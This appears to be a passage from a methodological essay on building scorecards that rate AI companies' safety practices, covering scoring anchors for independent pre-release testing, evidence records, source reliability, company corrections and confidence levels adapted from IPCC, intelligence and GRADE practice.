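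| Company | Average of the AI models | Author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 91.4 | 74 | 17.4 |
| OpenAI | 85.4 | 74 | 11.4 |
| Microsoft | 84.9 | 64 at most | 20.9 or more |
| Anthropic | 83.1 | 70 | 13.1 |
| Amazon | 80.4 | 64 | 16.4 |

The author is much harsher, as he says, but harshness alone would have lowered every company's score by a similar amount. Instead, the gap ranges from about 11 points to more than 20, and Microsoft falls from above Anthropic to at least six points below it. Some of this variation surely reflects real disagreement about the companies, but without anchors a reader can't tell how much. The author explains many of his individual scores in the post but doesn't describe what a lab needs for, say, 12 of the 20 points on computing power.

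Even a single rater can score inconsistently without anchors. The author gave Amazon, Microsoft and xAI 5 points each for their models but said the fives "mean very different things". Amazon and Microsoft got theirs for having access to everyone's models without owning any, and xAI got its five for owning competent models that trail the best. With an anchor, the author would have had to choose between scoring access and scoring ownership. The post also gives xAI "8 out of 5" in one category, a slip that would have been easier to catch with a written scale.

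### Anchors for independent testing before release

The following anchors are for one indicator, "independent testing before release", and need some definitions first. A *major model* is any new model that the lab offered to the public or to paying customers in the year before the cut-off date. The *flagship* is the most capable of these. A tester is *independent* if the lab doesn't own it, has no seat on its board and doesn't provide most of its income. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about these sorts of ties, and it regards payment from developers as limiting the independence of some testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

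| Score | What raters must be able to see |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lab states, or its own list of tests shows, that nobody outside it tested any major model before release. |
| 25 | The lab names an outside organisation that tested at least one major model before release. The lab's word is enough. |
| 50 | An independent tester confirms in its own document that it tested the flagship before release, had the model for at least two weeks, and says what it tested. |
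| 75 | Independent testers did the same for every major model and published most of their results themselves. |
| 100 | As for 75. In addition, public documents show that the testers needed no approval to publish, could test with the safeguards switched off, and finished before the lab's own staff began using the model widely. |

A lab gets the highest score for which it meets every condition. If the raters find no evidence either way, they mark the indicator unknown. The two-week figure is arbitrary, and a publisher might prefer one week or four, but some figure is needed to rule out a single afternoon's review by a friendly consultant. The last condition for 100 was added because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders completed their testing only after a period of broad use inside the company, which meant that any risk from that internal use came before the outside check.

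Lab A (invented) released two major models during the year, its flagship and a cheaper one. Outside testers covered both in their report of March 2026. According to the report, they had three weeks with each model. They published results for five of the six areas they examined and withheld the sixth, on biological weapons, for security reasons. In its own account from April, Lab A confirms this and adds that it approved the report before publication. Lab A therefore meets every condition for 75, but it can't score 100 because it approved the report.

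Lab B (also invented) publishes little, but its launch announcement names a security company that tested its only major model before release. The company has published nothing about the test, so Lab B gets 25. The test may have been excellent, and Lab B could reach 50 if the company published a one-page account of what it did and for how long.

Some labs will fall between two scores. Suppose Lab A's testers had published everything about the flagship but never seen the cheaper model. Lab A would then meet the conditions for 50 and some of those for 75, and a rater might want to give it 65. But nobody has written down what a 65 requires, so the next rater might choose 55 for the same facts. It is better to give 50 and note in the evidence record what was missing. The score then leaves out some information about Lab A, but readers can find it in the record.

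A publisher can test these anchors with Smith and Kendall's procedure in an afternoon. The publisher prints each condition on a card without its score, mixes in cards from other indicators, and asks a few colleagues to sort them by indicator and then by level. If several colleagues put "the testers needed no approval to publish" under information sharing, or rank it below the conditions for 75, the anchor needs revision. At least one colleague should know how labs outside the United States operate.

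### Unequal steps, and when to use fewer levels

Lab B can go from 25 to 50 with one page from its testers, if the test was long enough. To go from 50 to 75, a lab might need to hand over every model weeks before launch and let outsiders publish what they find. Each step adds 25 points, but the second requires much more of the lab.

The steps also differ in how much they tell a reader. Below 50 the only evidence is the lab's own word, so the first outside confirmation may well be the most informative step on the scale, even though it's among the cheapest. Someone who cares mainly about preventing accidents would probably value the step to 75 more, because an untested model can do harm however well outsiders tested the flagship. No spacing of the numbers will suit both that reader and one who mainly wants to know whether the lab's claims are true.

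The anchors put labs in order, but the distances between them are a convention. This matters when someone averages the scores or reports that a lab "gained 25 points". A publisher who wants the distances to be meaningful has to say what they measure, such as reduction in risk, and then ask judges to place each anchor on that scale, as in Smith and Kendall's third step. The anchors might then fall at 0, 15, 45, 80 and 100. For most lab scorecards, the evidence is too weak to justify this work, and evenly spaced numbers are good enough with a plain warning that the spacing is a convention.

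Five levels are often too many. Each extra level needs a condition that raters can observe and that some lab might plausibly meet, and for many indicators there aren't five of these. Rewards for people who report flaws, known as bug bounties, are a good case for three:

- 0: the lab has announced no programme.
- 50: the programme covers ordinary security flaws but not the behaviour of the model.
- 100: the programme also pays for ways around the model's safeguards.

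Based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence from June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral would get 0. xAI would get 50, because its programme explicitly excludes model behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI would get 100, because Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that defeats all its safeguards and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one against GPT-5.5. A rater could invent a 25 and a 75 based on the size of the reward, but the difference between $25,000 and $35,000 probably doesn't reflect a difference in safety.

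Yes-or-no scoring is simpler still, but it doesn't guarantee that raters will agree, as the White House commitments study showed with vague pledges. If raters in a trial run can't reliably tell two neighbouring levels apart, such as 25 and 50, the publisher should merge them unless a sharper condition can separate them. A short scale is also easier to revise as labs outgrow some of its anchors.

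## Recording and dating the evidence behind a score

Anchors tell a rater what a lab must show to get a 75. An evidence record lets somebody else check that the lab showed it. The invented Lab A got its 75 for independent testing before release on the strength of two documents. The sources half of the record might look like this, for a scorecard with a cut-off date of 30 April 2026 (every detail is invented):

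| Field | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The testers' report, version 1.0 | Lab A's account of its testing |
| Who made the claim | The outside testers, about their own work | Lab A, about itself |
| Claim | They tested both models before release and published most of the results | Lab A released only these two major models in the past year and approved the testers' report |
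| Publication date | 12 March 2026 | 9 April 2026 |
| Date the practice was observed | 5–26 January (flagship) and 2–23 February (cheaper model) | May 2025 to 9 April 2026 |
| Date retrieved | 14 April 2026 | 14 April 2026 |
| Archived copy | Saved PDF | Page saved in a public web archive |
| Passage relied on | "We had each model for 21 days before its release"; "Lab A's fee was 6% of our income" | "We reviewed and approved the report" |

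The other fields belong to the score as a whole:

- **Indicator:** independent testing before release. Score: 75.
- **Reasoning:** The testers are independent under the rubric, had more than two weeks with every major model, and published results for five of the six areas they examined. Lab A approved the report, which rules out 100.
- **What would change the score:** A third major model that nobody outside tested would lower it to 50. If Lab A turned out to own part of the testing company, it would fall to 25. For 100, Lab A would have to give up its right of approval and meet the other two conditions in that anchor.

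Filling in the fields shows that Lab A is the only source for the number of its major models. A 75 requires tests of *every* major model, and the testers had no way of knowing whether there were only two, as Lab A says. Lab A's list also ends on 9 April, three weeks before the cut-off date, so the rater still has to check that Lab A released nothing in between.

### Why one date isn't enough

The testers worked in January and February and published in March. A rater needs the testing dates to know which models and practices the evidence covers, and the publication date to know whether it counts for this edition.

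Evidence can be years older than the score it supports. Stelling and colleagues mention that in 2022 Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems nobody has listed in advance. They write that if the company's current framework doesn't include the practice, it is unclear whether to credit it, because the research may have been a discontinued experiment. SaferAI avoids this problem by scoring only the frameworks. A scorecard that rates practice will face it constantly, so it needs a limit on how old evidence can be. The anchors for outside testing already set one by counting only models released in the past year.

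The retrieval date and the archived copy protect the rater if a page changes or vanishes. Wang and colleagues found that companies often deprecate documents on their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. xAI dropped the capability thresholds from its draft framework, but a rater with a saved copy of the draft could still show that it had contained them. The Future of Life Institute used a public leaderboard in choosing which companies to grade, and it links to an archived copy dated 11 April 2026. DeepSeek had no top-ten model then and released its V4 model after the selection, so a reader who looked only at today's leaderboard might not understand the choice.

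Raters should also record searches that find nothing. For the six companies that didn't submit their own reports to the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. The agent found information that the team had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on 8. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people had to check everything it found. Because even a careful team can miss information, raters who enter "unknown" for Lab B should note where they looked, when, and in which languages. For the two Chinese companies, a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching.

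### How SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute show their evidence

SaferAI's records are easier to check. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning, and suggestions for improvement. These total more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per pair.

Meta, for example, got 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve companies. Its framework commits it to "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios pertaining to each of our catastrophic outcomes" and gives examples of such scenarios. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which score lower. A reader who thinks 41% is too harsh can use the same quotations to argue for a higher score. The suggestions for improvement also provide most of the information needed for the field "what would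 change the score".

SaferAI can keep its records simple because it uses only one type of source, the companies' own policies, and takes them at face value. The Future of Life Institute has to combine very different sources. It prefers the companies' own documents, uses investigative journalism for practices they haven't disclosed, and adds benchmark results and assessments by other research groups. It organises this evidence in grading sheets, which fill about 85 pages of the 2026 report. For each indicator, it explains what the indicator covers and why it matters, then sets out the evidence on each company.

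The Future of Life Institute also emails companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing and 6 about outside testing before release. The 2026 survey went out on 20 April, and five of the nine companies replied. The grading sheets highlight the survey answers, and an appendix prints them in full, so readers can tell which claims came from private correspondence and which were already public. The institute can't verify individual claims and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

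Some of the evidence is second-hand. For research on AI safety, the Future of Life Institute started from AI Lab Watch's list of publications, last updated in September 2025, and added later papers and missing companies itself. Anyone who reuses a list should record which list it was and when it was last updated, because the list is only current to that date.

The reasoning behind the Future of Life Institute's grades is harder to follow than the evidence. The institute averages its reviewers' letter grades for each domain and keeps the individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about companies they deal with, but a reader who disputes OpenAI's C+ for Risk Assessment can see all the evidence and still not know which part of it kept the grade below a B. A new scorecard would ideally collect evidence as widely as the Future of Life Institute and explain each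 score as SaferAI does.

### Cut-off dates and scores that newer documents have overtaken

Without a cut-off date, the lab that the raters score last has the longest time to improve. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the sheets on its cut-off date, 3 June 2026, and published the report in July. The report's introduction describes how Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June and the US government ordered the company to suspend it within days. The grades don't take this into account because it happened after the cut-off date.

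SaferAI assessed companies over a period rather than on a single day. When a company updated its framework during the period, Stelling and colleagues re-scored the affected criteria and reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency. This keeps the scores more current but takes more work, and it still leaves out changes made after the period ends. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, came too late to count, so the company's 34% score is for version 2.2. Anthropic had also published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored version 2.2 because it was more comprehensive, so readers know they hadn't missed the other document.

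A score like this 34% is still correct for version 2.2, but it shouldn't appear in the present tense, as in "Anthropic scores 34%", without the version and date. Readers should first check whether the publisher has issued a newer score. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. If there is no newer score, readers can search the new document for the passages quoted in the evidence record to see which parts of the old score probably still hold.

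Anthropic's 75% for having an executive in charge of risk probably still holds, because the Future of Life Institute looked at the policy after it changed and credits the company with a "Responsible Scaling Officer". But Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development, so any score based on the old pledge no longer applies to the current policy. Such a score should be marked unknown, not 0, until somebody reads the new text, and the old total can't be corrected by guessing.

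Some scorecards need a start date for evidence as well as a cut-off date. Wang and colleagues counted evidence up to 31 December 2024, and their automated searches for each company and indicator looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, the year of the first White House commitments. Without a start date, a company could get credit for keeping a promise because of something it did years before making it.

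### Which evidence to trust

Raters who find conflicting sources need some idea of which to believe. A common-sense ranking, from strongest to weakest, would be:

| Kind of evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test | The tester saw the model or practice directly | Narrow scope, little time, or a fee from the lab |
| Audited statement | An outsider compared the claim with internal records | The auditor may lack expertise or independence |
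| Company statement | The company knows what it does | It has reasons to flatter itself |
| Press report | Reporters can find what a company hides | Errors, or sources who saw only part of the story |
| Leak | It may be an original internal document | Raters often can't tell whether it is genuine or complete |

The ranking works well enough for Lab A, whose testers are more reliable sources on their own work than Lab A is. It works badly on questions where an honest answer would embarrass the company. The text of Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. A rater who always ranked the company's statement above outside reports would have scored Meta on the policy alone.

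Company statements also differ in credibility. OpenAI gained nothing by admitting that its outside testing finished only after broad internal use, so a rater can trust that admission more than a claim that the testing was excellent.

There is some direct evidence on whether AI companies report their own results accurately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs. It took one leading model from each of eight companies:

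| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Standard error of Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. But with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a published score had to differ from Epoch's by roughly 4 to 6 points to reach significance, so a company could have added 3 points to its result without being noticed. Mistral's figure came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that companies reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, but on average the seven are only about 1.1 points higher, which could easily be chance.

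Epoch's finding is mildly reassuring about results that anyone with access to the model can repeat, because a company that inflates its GPQA score risks exposure within days. It is poor support for believing what a lab says about an internal safety review, such as Lab A's, that nobody outside can rerun. A rater might reasonably treat a repeatable company claim almost like an independent test, and leave an unrepeatable one where it is in the ranking.

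Some raters avoid the problem by excluding whole categories of evidence. Wang and colleagues used only information that companies had deliberately disclosed, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. This approach suits a study of whether companies can show that they kept their promises. It would be a serious mistake on a scorecard of conduct, because no company would lose points for anything it chose not to disclose.

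Press reports and leaks are more useful as leads than as final evidence. A rater can trace a news story back to the court filing or other original document. This is worth doing even for simple facts, since the syndicated story on the AI Safety Index swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai when summarising a public table. If the rater can't confirm a leak, they can ask the lab about the allegation, record the answer and leave the score unchanged.

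### Letting companies correct the record

Raters make mistakes, and the companies they rate are often the first to spot them. The Transparency Index has the best-documented procedure for corrections. Wan and colleagues sent a draft to each of the 13 companies, including those that had ignored the earlier request for a report. The draft gave the evidence, score and justification for all 100 indicators. Companies had one week to respond initially, and many then exchanged long emails or held video meetings with the raters. Wan and colleagues later sent the companies the finished reports for a last check before publication.

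Companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These changes are large compared with Google's final lead over Amazon, which was two points (41 to 39).

Scores on the index are whole numbers, so the published average gain of 9.71 can't cover all 13 companies, but it could cover seven whose gains add up to 68. Seven companies submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM (2025), while the raters prepared the other six. The average therefore probably covers only the companies that were already cooperating, and it's unclear how much the others gained, if anything. The seven cooperating companies had also spent at least four weeks gathering answers before they saw a draft, while a company that hadn't taken part had one week and started from nothing.

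Replies can change what companies disclose as well as what raters know. Wan and colleagues report that 8 of their 13 companies now describe how they protect model weights from theft, partly because the index led some of them to make new disclosures. That is a success for an index of openness, but a scorecard of practice needs a stricter rule. During the reply period, a lab may supply evidence of what it did before the cut-off date, but anything it does after that date can count only in the next edition. For example, if Lab A waits until May to give up its right to approve reports, it can't have the points in an April edition.

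Corrections from companies will also mostly push scores up, because a company has reason to point out a score that is too low but not one that is too high. Raters can offset this bias by inviting outside researchers and former employees to challenge the drafts as well. They can also apply what they learn from one lab to the rest. If Lab A's reply shows that labs tend to describe outside testing in an obscure developer guide, the raters should look for Lab B's guide, even if Lab B never answers an email. Each record should state what changed after the company replied, and whether the raters had made an error or the company had published something new.

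## Attaching a confidence level to each score

A confidence level shows how far a score could move if the raters saw all the evidence and judged it by the same anchors. That evidence includes everything about the lab's practice up to the cut-off date, even internal files that no outsider has read. If a rater gives the invented Lab A a 75 for independent testing and marks it "high", they expect that a month with full access to Lab A's records would leave the score at or near 75.

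The confidence level is separate from how good the lab is. If the invented Lab B published a complete list of its tests that included no outside testers, Lab B would get a 0 with high confidence. The level also doesn't predict what a lab will do. A rater can be very sure that outsiders tested both of Lab A's models last winter and have no idea whether Lab A will hire them again.

People also confuse the confidence level with how certain the rater feels. A rater who has read only Lab A's press releases may feel surer of the score than one who has also read a critical report, because the first has seen no reason to doubt it. The level should therefore depend on features of the evidence that another person can check.

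The confidence level also depends on what the score measures. SaferAI's raters had Anthropic's whole policy to work from, so their 34% could be wrong as a score for that document only if they misread or misjudged the text. The same 34% would deserve a low confidence level as an estimate of how well Anthropic manages risk in practice.

### What published lab scorecards report

None of the five main lab scorecards appears to print a confidence level or a range next to each score. The White House commitments study and the Transparency Index both report how often two raters agreed, but only for the whole scorecard, so a reader can't tell which scores are least reliable. SaferAI gives quotations and reasoning for each score, so a reader can judge the evidence, but must do so one score at a time.

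The Future of Life Institute could publish the spread of its seven reviewers' grades without naming them. This would help readers distinguish a C+ that every reviewer agreed on from one that averages three As and four Ds. But the spread would measure only disagreement, not accuracy, since seven experts who read the same incomplete evidence can all agree on the wrong grade.

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical researchers have worked on this problem for much longer, and each field has a written system that people who rate AI labs can borrow from.

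### The IPCC's grid of evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, needs its many author teams to mean the same thing by "high confidence". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told the teams to begin by rating the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, given its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rating agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine squares, with confidence rising towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high.

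The team then chooses one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Two teams in the same square of the grid can choose different levels, but each has to publish what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account" of how it judged the evidence.

The grid is useful because the same confidence level can have different causes. A rater might have medium confidence in one score because there is a single good report, and in another because five reports contradict each other. The rater needs to find more sources in the first case and work out which reports are right in the second. Lab A's two documents would probably count as medium evidence with high agreement. Lab B's launch announcement is limited evidence, and there is no other source to compare it with.

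When evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell teams to report that instead of a confidence level. They also say teams should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier values. They suggest that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts, because otherwise the group's ranges may be too narrow. On a lab scorecard, each rater should privately record a score and a confidence level before seeing anyone else's.

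Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading the IPCC's confidence levels as probabilities. Authors who can estimate a probability use a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

### ICD 203 and the difference between likelihood and confidence

Because US intelligence analysts make predictions, they have to report both likelihood and confidence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, sets the rules. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts must express the likelihood of an event in fixed terms with fixed ranges, such as "unlikely" for 20–45%, "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. Confidence describes the basis for the judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic.

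ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If a forecaster wrote "we have moderate confidence that Lab A will probably use outside testers again", readers couldn't tell whether "moderate" lowers the probability. Two sentences are clearer: "Lab A will probably use outside testers again. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because we have seen the contract but don't know when it ends."

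ODNI also lists factors that affect how much to trust a source, including its access to the facts, motivation, possible bias, expertise and age. These often conflict on a lab scorecard. Lab A, for example, has the best access to its own records but also the strongest motive to make them sound good.

However, ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence in the directive. A critique from the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, reports that under an earlier version with the same gap, most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. Senior readers found the results confusing. Analysts also seemed to default to "moderate", and readers learn almost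 nothing from a level that nearly every judgement receives.

The critique also argues that likelihood and confidence are "separate but not separable". It gives the nonsensical example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then reports low confidence. The two statements conflict because poor evidence can't justify near certainty.

This problem mostly doesn't affect lab scores, because a score isn't a probability. A rater can reasonably give a 75 with low confidence, but a 100 with low confidence should worry an editor if the anchor for 100 is demanding. For example, a lab gets 100 on the independent testing indicator only if public documents show that it met every condition, so a rater with low confidence in those documents has probably chosen the wrong score.

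### GRADE and its reasons for rating down

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for judging medical evidence, and its levels are the closest to what a lab scorecard needs. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, define four of them by how near the truth is likely to be to the estimate:

- **High:** the true effect of a treatment lies close to the estimate.
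- **Moderate:** it is probably close but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** it may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** it probably is substantially different.

Reviewers start from the type of study. As *Core GRADE 4* (2025) explains, randomised trials begin at high and non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers then look for five problems, each of which can cost one or two levels. All five have rough equivalents on a lab scorecard:

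| Reason to rate down | In medicine | On a lab scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The people measuring the outcome know which patients got the treatment | The lab decides what its testers can see |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | A lab and its former employees describe the same policy differently |
| Indirectness | Trials measured bone density, but the question is about fractures | The lab has promised a test, but the question is whether it took place |
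| Imprecision | There were too few patients to pin down the effect | The testers tried only a handful of attacks |
| Publication bias | Companies may have shelved unfavourable trials | The lab can stop its testers from publishing |

Schünemann and colleagues give an example of severe indirectness. Good trials show that antiviral drugs work against seasonal flu, but a panel writing advice on bird flu rated that evidence two levels lower because the viruses may respond differently. Evidence about a lab's previous flagship model is indirect in the same way when the rater is scoring the new one.

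*Core GRADE 4* advises suspecting publication bias when a body of evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. A rater who has four short, favourable reports on Lab A's models, all funded by Lab A, should consider whether unfavourable reports went unpublished.

Reviewers may also raise the level, for example when a treatment has a very large effect. They don't simply add up the problems. Schünemann and colleagues describe a reviewer who has three slight doubts, none serious enough to lower the level. That reviewer could reasonably choose either high or moderate, but must explain the choice. Schünemann and colleagues think GRADE's great merit is that it makes people state their judgements openly, and they don't claim that everyone will reach the same one.

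The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* now defines certainty as how sure we are that the true effect lies in a particular range or on one side of a threshold. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have reviewers choose this target, then judge whether the estimate is precise enough for it. How confident we can be depends on the target. For example, Lab B's score of 25 could easily be wrong, but a buyer who insists on at least 75 can be very confident that Lab B falls short, because its testers have published nothing and it therefore can't meet the conditions for 75.

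A scorecard can borrow all of this without claiming to use GRADE. The GRADE Working Group publishes minimum requirements for that claim and discourages modified versions.

### A rule for choosing the level

For a lab scorecard, three levels and five yes-or-no questions are probably enough. The questions apply to the facts that decide the score. Here they are for the two invented labs:

| Question | Lab A (75) | Lab B (25) |
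|---|---|---|
| Do at least two sources know the facts independently of each other? | Yes, the testers and Lab A | No, only Lab B |
| Does at least one source know the practice first-hand? | Yes | Yes, Lab B arranged the test |
| Is the evidence recent enough to cover the models that count? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the sources agree? | Yes | Doesn't apply to one source |
| Does at least one source have little to gain from the claim? | Yes, Lab A's fee is only 6% of the testers' income | No |
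| **Level** | **High** | **Low** |

A score gets a high confidence level if none of the answers is "no", a moderate one if one is, and a low one if two or more are. Five news stories based on the same press release count as one source.

The last question is about the particular claim, and the answer is "no" if the claim serves its source's interests. OpenAI's admission that its outside testing finished late gets one "no" because it has only one source. It didn't serve OpenAI's interests, so it gets no second "no", and the rule gives it moderate confidence. A boast from OpenAI alone would get both and be rated low confidence.

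A score can also depend on several facts, and its confidence level should match the least certain one. For Lab A's 75, that is the number of major models, which only Lab A has confirmed. The rater therefore has to look for a third model in price lists, developer pages and the press. A company can't easily hide a product it is selling, so finding none is decent independent evidence that there isn't one. Without that search, the 75 would deserve a low confidence level, because the only source for the number of models would be a lab with an interest in the score.

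The rater might also worry that Lab A approved the testers' report before publication. This would be a serious problem for a score of how safe the models are, because Lab A could have removed the worst findings. It matters less for a score that depends on whether the tests took place and most of the results were published. The testers published results for five areas, so this score would fall only if Lab A were hiding tests in several more.

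Five questions can't capture this kind of reasoning, so raters should be free to move the level by one step if they write down why. Like GRADE, the rule is meant to give everyone the same starting point and make departures from it visible.

### Turning levels into ranges

Readers still need to know what "high" confidence means in points. The ranges below are stipulated and not yet based on data. The publisher promises that fuller evidence would leave a score within its range 80% of the time.

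| Level | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | ±5 points | Lab A's 75 becomes 70–80 |
| Moderate | ±15 points | A score of 60 becomes 45–75 |
| Low | ±30 points | Lab B's 25 becomes 0–55 |

Lab B's range would run from −5 to 55, but the scale starts at 0, so the publisher cuts the range to 0–55. A score of 90 with low confidence likewise has a range of 60–100. After such a cut, the score is no longer in the middle of its range, so Lab B's score has more room to go up than down.

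The ranges go against the IPCC's advice because they turn confidence into a probability. The IPCC can keep the two apart because it has a second scale for probabilities. A lab scorecard usually has space for one word, and if that word isn't tied to a numerical range, nobody can show that the publisher uses it too freely.

There is a complication for single indicators. The anchors for independent testing are 25 points apart, so a new look at the evidence will either leave Lab A at 75 or move it by at least 25. The range of 70–80 then amounts to a promise that the score has an 80% chance of staying exactly where it is. A moderate range of 60–90 would make the same promise, because it also contains no anchor except 75. A rater who thinks the chance of moving a whole step is greater than one in five should write "low", even if the five questions point to moderate. The moderate level is more useful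 for scores that can fall between anchors, such as an average across a dimension. (The range for an average needs its own calculation, since errors on different indicators may partly cancel.)

The 0–55 range for Lab B's indicator contains the anchors 0, 25 and 50, all of which are real possibilities. Lab B's internal records might show that the test never took place, which would mean a 0, or they might contain a full report from the security company confirming three weeks of testing, which would mean a 50.

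### Why the score shouldn't be multiplied by confidence

Multiplying the score by the confidence level would mislead readers. If a lab scored 80 and the rater was only half confident, the publisher would print 40, and readers would conclude that the raters found mediocre practice, when they actually found signs of good practice that they couldn't confirm. Under the ranges above, even a low-confidence 80 runs from 50 to 100, so 40 is a value the raters themselves considered unlikely.

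Multiplying also gives this lab the same score as one with a well-documented 40, although the first lab might need only to publish a report it already has, while the second needs to change what it does. Any doubt also lowers the score, so a lab with a poorly documented 10 would drop to 5, although fuller evidence could easily have raised it.

The best argument for multiplying each score by its confidence level is that it rewards labs for publishing more. That is a reasonable aim, but a separate disclosure dimension can achieve it without changing the meaning of every other score. Statisticians sometimes adjust uncertain estimates, but they usually move them towards the average of similar cases, not towards 0. If similar labs averaged 50, an uncertain 80 might become 65. This can improve predictions, but on a public scorecard it would give a lab credit or blame for what other labs do.

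Schünemann and colleagues say the defining feature of GRADE is that it separates the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can have excellent evidence that a drug has a small effect and still recommend it only weakly. A scorecard should keep each score separate from its confidence level for the same reason.

### When to write "unknown"

A rater who chooses the low confidence level claims to know only a little more than someone guessing blindly. If the true scores on an indicator were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who knew nothing about the labs and guessed 50 every time would be within 30 points for 60% of them. The low level requires being within 30 points for 80%, so a rater needs at least some evidence to justify it.

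Raters should write "unknown" if they can't say that any score is less likely than the others. Without the launch announcement, the rater couldn't have told whether Lab B had excellent outside testing or none, and a 25 would have been made up. The announcement gives the rater a reason to prefer 25 to 0, and the testers' silence rules out 75 and 100, so the rater can give a score even though the evidence is thin.

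A rater can also mark a score as unknown when the evidence conflicts. If one credible source supports a 0 and another supports a 100, a score of 50 is wrong whichever source is right. The rater should record both accounts and leave out the score until someone can settle the question. Readers can treat an unknown score as anything from 0 to 100, which matters when they compare labs that disclose different amounts of information.

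Raters can also choose "unknown" to avoid annoying a company. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and raters should follow the same rule. A publisher can discourage this use of "unknown" by printing how many scores fell into each confidence level and how many were unknown. The counts would also show whether raters had started to mark everything "moderate".

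### Testing the levels

A publisher can check whether its ranges hold by scoring the same labs again later with better evidence. Suppose raters gave 40 scores a high confidence level in the April 2026 edition. A year later, court documents, audits and replies from the labs have filled many of the gaps in the evidence. A second group of raters scores the same 40 items, and 30 of the new scores are within 5 points of the old ones. The ranges therefore held for 75% of the scores, compared with the promised 80%.

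A result of 30 out of 40 is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 80%. If the rate were exactly 80%, chance alone would produce 30 or fewer about 27% of the time. A result of 27 or fewer would be more worrying, because it would happen only about 4% of the time. With 400 scores, a 75% result would be very hard to explain by chance. These calculations assume that the errors are unrelated. In practice, one misleading document from Lab A could spoil several scores at once, so the evidence is weaker than the number of scores suggests.

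If the ranges turn out too narrow, the publisher can sort the 40 changes from smallest to largest. The size of the 32nd change is the range that would have covered 80% of them. If it is 9 points, the publisher can widen the high-confidence range to ±9, or keep ±5 and make the rule for a high level stricter. If all 40 low-confidence scores stayed within 30 points, that range was too wide, and the raters knew more than their confidence level implied.

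The second group has to score what the lab was doing before the original cut-off date. If Lab A stopped using outside testers in June 2026, that doesn't make its April score wrong, and counting the change as an error would make the raters look less accurate than they were. The second group should also use the original anchors. It should not see the original scores, because raters tend to stay close to earlier values.

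Raters will sometimes disagree even when the evidence hasn't changed. In the White House study, two raters gave the same answer on only 75.6% of the yes-or-no questions. If another scorecard's raters disagreed that often, its high-confidence scores could miss the 80% target without any new evidence. To check for this, the publisher can give the second group the old evidence for some items. If the scores still change, the anchors need work, and more research into the labs won't help.

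The raters can run an easier test of their confidence levels before publication. They can record the levels before they send drafts to the companies, then see which scores change after the companies reply. But since companies' corrections mostly raise scores, this test will miss many scores that are too high.

In both tests, better evidence is more likely to turn up for labs that answer emails or end up in court. A lab like Lab B may do neither, yet its scores most need testing. The publisher should therefore pick the scores to re-check at random, look for new evidence on each, and report how many re-checks it had to abandon because none had come out.

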